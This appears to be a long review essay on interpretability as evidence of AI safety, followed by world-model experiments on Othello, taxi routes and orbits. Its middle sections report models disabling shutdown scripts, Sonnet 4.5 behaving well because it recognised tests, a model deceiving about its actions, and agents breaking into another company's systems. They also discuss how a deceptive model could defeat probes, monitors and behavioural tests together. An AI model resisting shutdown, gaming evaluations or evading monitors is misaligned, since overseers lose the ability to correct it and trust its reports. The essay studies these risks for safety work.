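The last column concerns Yudkowsky's point 27. Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the report changes. The standard requires that the model has really stopped caring about gold coins. In 2022, Hubinger saw a good deal of progress at level 1, some at level 2 and essentially none at level 3.

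Level 7 appears twice because he thinks the two tasks are about equally hard. Analysts might be able to understand a deceptive model only if they had followed its training closely enough to see it start planning to hide. A finished model could evade them with a fairly simple policy, such as acting well until something very strange happens. He compares this to a person who learns to beat a lie detector without knowing in detail how their brain stores thoughts.

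Levels 4 and 5 are therefore awkward to use, because they give reliable answers only about models that aren't deceptive, and an evaluator who can't detect deception doesn't know which models those are. Hubinger's solution is level 6, which developers could use to prevent something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, throughout training. If they could do this, he would regard alignment as within reach. But the plan fails if a model can become deceptive without the supposed requirement, and he notes that a model that doesn't plan far ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

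He expects ordinary training to be an easier opponent than a deceptive model because it changes the parameters in small steps that analysts could follow. But training also has some advantages, since it acts directly on the model's internals and uses far more computation. The order of the levels is therefore a guess, as he says.

### Interpretable models and access for auditors

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes relying on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, so a person affected by a decision may be given a wrong explanation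 of it. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule is demanding for courts and hospitals, where the data often come in tables with meaningful columns, but it places almost no restriction on large language models, because nobody has an interpretable model that performs as well.

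*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, argues that outside auditors of AI systems, including language models, need more than permission to send inputs and read outputs. They should also be able to examine parameters and activations, fine-tune the model, and see documents about its data and training. With access to the internals, auditors can search for inputs that cause failures much more efficiently than by guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally display. To limit the risk of leaks, auditors could work through a restricted interface or at a secure site.

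Access alone doesn't produce understanding, but auditors without it have to accept whatever the developer tells them about its model's internals.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagines a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safety measures. Developers would scan a model, try to fix any faults and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

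Amodei wrote in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability can reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal therefore seems to reflect when interpretability would be needed more than when he expected it to be ready.

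Even if Anthropic meets the goal, the result will fall well short of Hubinger's standard. If a scan finds most faults, say 90%, an evaluator who sees a clean result still has to consider the other 10%. A deceptive model's faults are the most likely to be missed. Repeatedly scanning and treating a model also works only if the treatment doesn't teach it to pass the scan. The essay doesn't define "reliably" or list the problems that count, so people could disagree in 2027 about whether Anthropic has succeeded.

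According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This is discouraging for oversight in general, but it concerns monitoring models rather than examining their internals, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic will reach its goal.

### Safety cases

Developers need a way to present their evidence, whatever it is. Six British industries already use safety cases for this, according to *Safety Cases* (2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to training as well as release, so a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to build. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context, so a case for a chatbot that only answers questions wouldn't cover the same model with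 access to a company's servers.

A safety case doesn't have to cover a model's internals. Anthropic has written that the cleanest argument for the safety of current models is probably that they lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, which capability tests can support. That argument fails once a model has the ability. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve, at that time required safety cases for some higher levels of risk, but the company admitted that it wasn't obvious how to make one for certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. These are the models that Hubinger wanted to be understood.

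### What OpenAI requires

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its own training runs, two months after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

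The documentation covers how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set the levels of recognition that would block a run. They should also hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, from the automated graders that determine its rewards. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less useful for monitoring.

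A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the senior leaders who review the case include the safety head and the chief scientist, and that any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid. This partly meets Casper's demand, although it doesn't promise them the model's parameters.

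None of these measures requires anyone to explain a model's activations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This reasoning is text that the model outputs. It can be very informative, but it doesn't have to describe the computation that produced the answer.

The guidelines come closest to Hubinger's idea in their rules for investigating incidents. After a serious case of misaligned behaviour, researchers must look for its cause in the training process, for example by removing one ingredient or resampling the model's behaviour. This resembles his suggestion that companies should explain every failure after the fact, and it may count as understanding in his sense, because he didn't insist on reading the model's internals. But the rules only apply to failures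 that somebody has noticed.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. So behavioural tests can stop a release, at least when the model doesn't hide the fault. Thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

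OpenAI has since suggested a requirement that rises with capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed threshold. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on how well the model can be monitored. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

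The thresholds would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious problem for any rule like Hubinger's, because if perplexity understated a model's capabilities, the requirement for that model would be too weak.

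### Anthropic's policy and the law

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on risk reports, in which the company assesses its safeguards and the dangers of its models, and on roadmaps for future safety work. Interpretability results can support a risk report, but the policy doesn't require the company to explain a model's internals before releasing it.

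The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it commits them to evaluate serious risks and to explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require them to explain how the models work internally. OpenAI (2026) says its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight.

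| Standard | What the developer must show | Over which inputs | Who checks | Has any model met it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | What sort of model it got and why, well enough to catch dangerous failures | All, including inputs testers can't produce | Undecided | He knew of no clear example in 2023 |
| Rudin | That no interpretable model performs as well | The cases the model will decide | Undecided | Yes, simple models for some decisions on tabular data |
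| Casper and co-authors | Parameters, activations and training documents, for inspection | Whatever auditors choose | Outside auditors | Concerns access, so there is no pass mark |
| Amodei's 2027 aim | A scan that reliably finds most problems | Not specified | Anthropic | Goal not yet due |
| Anthropic's policy | A reasoned assessment of risks and safeguards | Chosen tests and expected uses | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | Anthropic releases models under it |
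| OpenAI's training guidelines | That training, containment and monitoring keep risk acceptable | Training runs and stress tests | Senior leaders, internal critics and auditors | In use; OpenAI separately withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| EU code | That the remaining serious risk is acceptable | Chosen tests and foreseeable uses | The company, outside evaluators and the AI Office | OpenAI says its practices align |

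Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was too undeveloped for it to be clear what a law about model internals should tell companies to do. He preferred instead a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see which were more careful. Laws are moving in roughly this direction. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul summit, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that new legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account. Disclosure is a reasonable first step while nobody can define a pass mark, but a company that made no use of interpretability could comply with Amodei's rule by saying so.

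## The view that internal analysis is one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants developers to use interpretability but doesn't expect it to show that an advanced system is safe. He used to think it was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he explains why he changed his mind.

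### Why Nanda doesn't expect a guarantee

Nanda used to accept the argument that only examining a system's internals can show whether it is honest, because a clever deceptive system can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. He now thinks this argument applies a double standard, because the people who make it see the deep flaws in behavioural tests but assume that interpretability has none as serious.

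Nanda thinks internal analysis has several limitations. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools make errors, and analysts can misinterpret the features they find. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a model's internals, so analysts have trouble telling whether their own explanations are improving. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special-case rules and partly learned heuristics alongside some orderly structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the orderly part, but he can't be sure. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models, and a capable system might learn to compute in ways that a particular tool can't read. Failing to find deception is therefore very weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive, although finding it would be informative.

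Nanda concludes that no current line of research, internal or external, will produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor a superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. That leaves three options: not building such a system, relying on earlier AI systems to discover better methods, or deploying it without reliable safeguards. He isn't very confident in this forecast, which covers only research by humans. He says he can't predict what a huge number of AIs doing research might achieve.

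One reader suggested that if analysts understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around the problem by running only that part, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that the "understood" part could still carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations, and that a very large number of rules that each make sense might combine into something nobody expected. He thought the idea could help if someone solved these problems, but doubted it was practical.

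In the meantime, he would use every imperfect method available. Interpretability can provide probes that take little compute and run all the time. It can improve behavioural tests, for example by making a model less likely to detect that it is being tested. When a model does something strange, such as putting a security flaw in important code, interpretability can also suggest explanations, which investigators can then check by other means. He expects most of the benefit to come with systems short of superintelligence, which could still be very dangerous but should be easier to control.

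According to a summary of Rob Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this means analysts would miss about 19% of what the model was representing.

### How layers combine

Suppose a developer has three safeguards: a probe, a behavioural test and a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. Each misses 10% of faults. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

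0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, which would just meet Nanda's 99.9% standard. If they all fail on the same faults, together they miss 10%, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of faults that get past every safeguard for some common reason, and suppose that the safeguards fail independently on the rest. To miss 10% overall, each must miss a share q of the remaining faults, where s + (1 − s)q = 0.1. Together, n safeguards then miss

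s + (1 − s)qⁿ

| Faults that get past every safeguard | Missed by three safeguards | Missed by four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 10% |

If even one fault in a hundred gets past every safeguard, three safeguards miss about ten times as many faults as they would if they failed independently, and adding a fourth barely helps. Nanda therefore values interpretability because it makes different mistakes from other methods, even if it isn't more accurate. A probe that missed half of all faults would still halve the number that got through, as long as its failures were independent of the other safeguards' failures.

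Some kinds of deception could defeat all three safeguards at once. Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), quotes Hubinger's warning that a deceptively aligned model need not be planning any deception. It may behave well whenever there is a clear overseer because that is a good general policy for gaining influence. Such a model may have no plan to deceive until an opportunity arises, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Until then, it would pass the behavioural test, its chain of thought would contain no plot, and a probe for plotting would find nothing.

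A capable opponent can also prepare for all the safeguards together. One commenter on Nanda's essay compared safeguards to making the chess program Stockfish start without its queen, which lets a strong human player beat it. Nanda answered that Stockfish was trained for normal chess, whereas a superintelligence would know about probes and monitors and could reason about how to get past them. Another commenter mentioned a version of the chess program Leela that was trained to play without its queen. Its rating is reportedly between 2000 and 2700, roughly from strong club player to top grandmaster, depending on how much time the players have.

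The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the safeguards. The 0.1% figure assumes that every safeguard examines every case, which is expensive. Nanda suggests running a cheap probe on every case and a more expensive test only when the probe fires. If each independently misses 10% of faults, this arrangement catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and misses 19%, which is worse than using either alone on every case. It saves money and reduces false alarms, but the developer has to set the probe to fire on even weak evidence of a fault, or it will miss too many.

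### The chain of thought as a layer

Nanda considers monitoring a model's chain of thought an easier way to improve safety than interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how his team used this monitoring to investigate models that resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model solves maths problems on a computer and learns that the machine will shut down if the model asks for the next problem. The model can disable the shutdown script, and models sometimes do this even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

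The researchers found another explanation for this apparent drive for self-preservation by reading the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without examining any activations. The model was confused about which instruction took priority, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

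The change of prompt was important because a chain of thought may not be a faithful explanation. Nanda expects this to be less of a problem on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where the model probably needs the text to store intermediate results, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. If he is right, monitors should be better at catching harm that requires a lot of reasoning than harm a model can do without any.

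Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models know they are language models and can infer that someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought.

Future systems may not reason in words. One commenter works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. They thought it reasonably likely that the systems most in need of control would reason in a form people couldn't read, so their group's research had assumed that nobody could monitor the chain of thought. Another commenter suspected that training models against a monitor would do more damage than a move away from reasoning in words. If OpenAI is right that more capable models are harder to monitor, a monitor that misses 10% of faults in one model may miss many more in the next.

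### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, disappointed by the progress of that work, including its own results with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing what level of accuracy would make them useful.

The team now starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as rewriting a prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

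The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for test awareness much as Heidari and colleagues did, but from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

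The 8% may not be an accurate estimate of how the model behaves in real use. The direction might also have included something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team acknowledges this possibility but doesn't think it happened. Some other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, and it didn't require a complete account of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says they are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

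Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might score perfectly on lies in which the model writes "I should lie now" and still fail on strategic deception. The team recommends repeatedly checking whether a task still represents the real problem. But the team most wants to make future systems safe, and nobody can run that check on them.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after Nanda's talk, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a model's mechanisms to be especially useful when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour,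 for example that the model is honest or that it is scheming.

He also argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future systems. For example, subtracting a direction changed how Sonnet 4.5 behaved, but that doesn't show that the same method will work on its successors. This is a good reason for some researchers to study mechanisms, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to judge a model this year.

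Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks ways to measure progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. Gao's group can explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, but only in new models it trained to be easier to interpret. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible.

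One commenter on Gao's essay thought it was impossible to answer a question about a model with certainty, because a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model made the answer wrong. The commenter couldn't see how Gao's programme differed from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for answers that were more robust but not certain. The two sides are fairly close on what to do, since this commenter wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, and DeepMind's team calls reverse engineering "one bet among several".

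Another objection is that the pragmatic approach could filter out important discoveries. A commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that don't have its overhead, so work survives if it outperforms them, whether or not it produces any understanding. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

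### Doubts about bottom-up analysis

Segerie goes further than Nanda and suspects that almost anything researchers want to do with interpretability is easier without it. In 2023, he wrote that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it through ordinary prompting. The shutdown investigation fits his view fairly well, but the work on Sonnet 4.5 doesn't. Tests realistic enough to fool that model would have been very difficult to create, and DeepMind's team couldn't think of a method it expected to work better than altering the activations.

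Segerie's criticism of plans to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones is stronger. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a gun. He compares features to atoms, because it is hard to tell from individual atoms whether the substance they form is poisonous. Dangerous abilities such as hacking depend on many harmless parts, including knowledge of the date and of what users want. A model can also rely on things outside itself. If it follows a recipe book, nobody can fully explain its behaviour without reading the book.

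Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the bottom-up approach is a mistake. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to explain a model neuron by neuron. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model more than a billionfold. Some compression is possible, but it tends to lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

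They also think the field has a poor record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried another set of sentences. DeepMind spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, but the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

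Defenders answer that difficulty is no reason to give up. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This doesn't answer the argument about compression, but that argument applies mainly to short explanations of everything a model does. Anthropic, for example, needed to know only whether Sonnet 4.5 was recognising tests. The comparison with weather also has a weakness, because a model, unlike a storm, may behave differently when someone is testing it.

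Hendrycks and Hiscott still support studying internals, but they prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's fix for Sonnet 4.5 was of this kind, and DeepMind's team now favours similar methods, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article suggests. The two are more hopeful than Nanda about what such methods can achieve. When a commenter mentioned a probe that reportedly detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

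## Experiments on whether trained networks hold recoverable world-models

Probes exceed 99% accuracy on one small network that learned the board game Othello. Researchers study networks like this because they can calculate the true position after every move and check what they find inside the network against it. Nobody can do that for most of what a chatbot has learned, so much of the evidence on learned world-models comes from board games, a street map and simulated planets.

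### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't show the position directly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary labels, one for every square that starts empty. The data did not describe the board or show which labels stood for neighbouring squares. The network only had to continue a game with legal moves, whether or not they were good ones. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

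On new games, the top choice of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random parameters, because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. The table shows the share of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

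| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The control tests whether the second probe could have computed the board state by itself. On the untrained network, the probe did hardly better than a weighted sum, so most of its success on the trained networks came from what those networks had learned.

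Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this board. They changed one disc at a time by adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched the new position. They had to do this at several layers, because later layers partly restored the old position. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit.

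A second set of 1,000 altered boards contained only positions that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these with the edit and 2.59 without it. It can't have memorised these positions, so the result is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from something like a board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, read the board from the random-games network with a weighted sum at 99.6% accuracy. The earlier failure of weighted sums had seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form. They changed only the labels, training the probe to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours") instead of black from white.

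A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = s × t

| Whose turn | Disc | s | t | s × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black's | Yours | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White's | Mine | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
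| White's | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

No weighted sum of s and t gives the last column, because the weight on s would have to be positive on black's turn and negative on white's. A weighted sum can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of all squares. If it gets all of those right and half the disc colours right by chance, it scores about 0.53 + 0.47/2, or 77%. The weighted sums for black and white scored between 75% and 80% in the two studies, so they probably identified little except which squares were empty.

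The network codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, which is sensible because it has to find legal moves for both sides in turn and the rules are the same for each. The first researchers thought of the discs as black and white, as most people would, and that choice made the board look tangled when the same activations had a simple description. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In Othello there are only a few descriptions to try, but an analyst looking for the concept of injury in a large model would have no such short list, and a failed probe might only mean that the analyst had picked the wrong description.

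The right description also made editing easier. The researchers could turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. They could erase a disc in the same way. They also found an unexpected feature for whether a disc has just changed colour. Subtracting it shifted the network's moves towards those that would be legal if the disc had not changed colour.

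Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This fits Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds learn the same concepts, but it is a weak test of that hypothesis because all seven models learned the same game from the same sort of data.

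### Valid turns on an impossible map

A network's legal moves are much weaker evidence of a world-model than they appear. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. The only rule is not to use a full column, so a program that picks a column at random and remembers nothing will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

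The main experiment used the start and end points of recorded taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers generated routes between these points on a map of 4,580 intersections and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some from random wandering. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was possible. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

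To look for a map behind these results, the researchers compared pairs of different routes, r₁ and r₂, that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Write L(r) for the set of continuations the network permits after route r, meaning that it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there, so a network with a proper map should satisfy

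L(r₁) = L(r₂)

They also took routes ending at different places and checked whether the network identified the continuations that are possible from one place but not the other.

| Training routes | Current intersection read correctly by a probe | Same-place pairs with matching continuations | Real differences between places recovered | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
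| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The same-place test is harsh, because a pair fails if a single turn falls just below the 1% threshold after one route and just above it after the other. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the map is wrong. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map each network's routes implied, using a program that added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for a route. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network wasn't just following a good map and making occasional mistakes.

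The detours show a practical consequence of an incoherent map. The researchers randomly replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. A tester who tried only ordinary trips would have thought this network excellent. But the network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three in four turns were detours, although its implied map was also impossible. An incoherent map is evidently a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict failure.

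The researchers also ran the same-place test on the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced it off its usual moves. Earlier tests had made the two networks look similar. This is discouraging for larger systems, because the text people write is more like championship play than random legal moves, in that it covers what people tend to do and leaves out most of what they could do.

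### Orbits without gravitation

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the street study, tests whether a network trained on orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation or only learns to predict where planets will be. Johannes Kepler made such predictions possible in the early seventeenth century by describing orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to problems Kepler's rules can't address.

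Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. To test for a world-model, they trained the network a little further on a few examples of a new task and looked at its predictions for cases the examples didn't cover. They assumed that a network with a world-model would use it to generalise from those examples. They did not probe the network's activations.

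The new task was to give the force on a planet. Newton's law for this is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then ran an automated search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance altogether. A simple method that was given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

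The task isn't entirely fair, because a light planet and a heavy one would follow almost the same orbit, so the orbit alone doesn't reveal the force on either. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training. A network that had the inverse-square rule could have used them to work out the rest. More generally, extra training shows what a network learns easily, and the original network might have contained something like a force that the new training failed to use.

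Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to output the board. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. It seemed to keep just enough of the position to do its original task. Learning Othello still helped with other tasks, so it would be wrong to say that such a network has no world-model. After extra training to identify which colour had more discs, a network that had first learned the game was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one that started from random parameters.

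The researchers also gave a small version of the force task to three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's track with ten correct force values and had to supply the rest. Most results were poor. The models' training text surely included the law of gravitation, but the researchers didn't state in the prompt that the values were forces. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

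### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had missed gravitation. One cause was the way it received positions. The original study had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so at the start of training neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. The network never fully learned which bins were close together, so it lacked the reliable distances needed to compute gravitational force. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from its labels with a weighted sum, a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

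They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A second cause then became visible, the number of past positions the network could use. By Newton's laws, two are enough to predict the next:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is a short time step and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. If the record is long, a network can instead fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it. The table shows how well a weighted sum of the activations recovered each kind of quantity.

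| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

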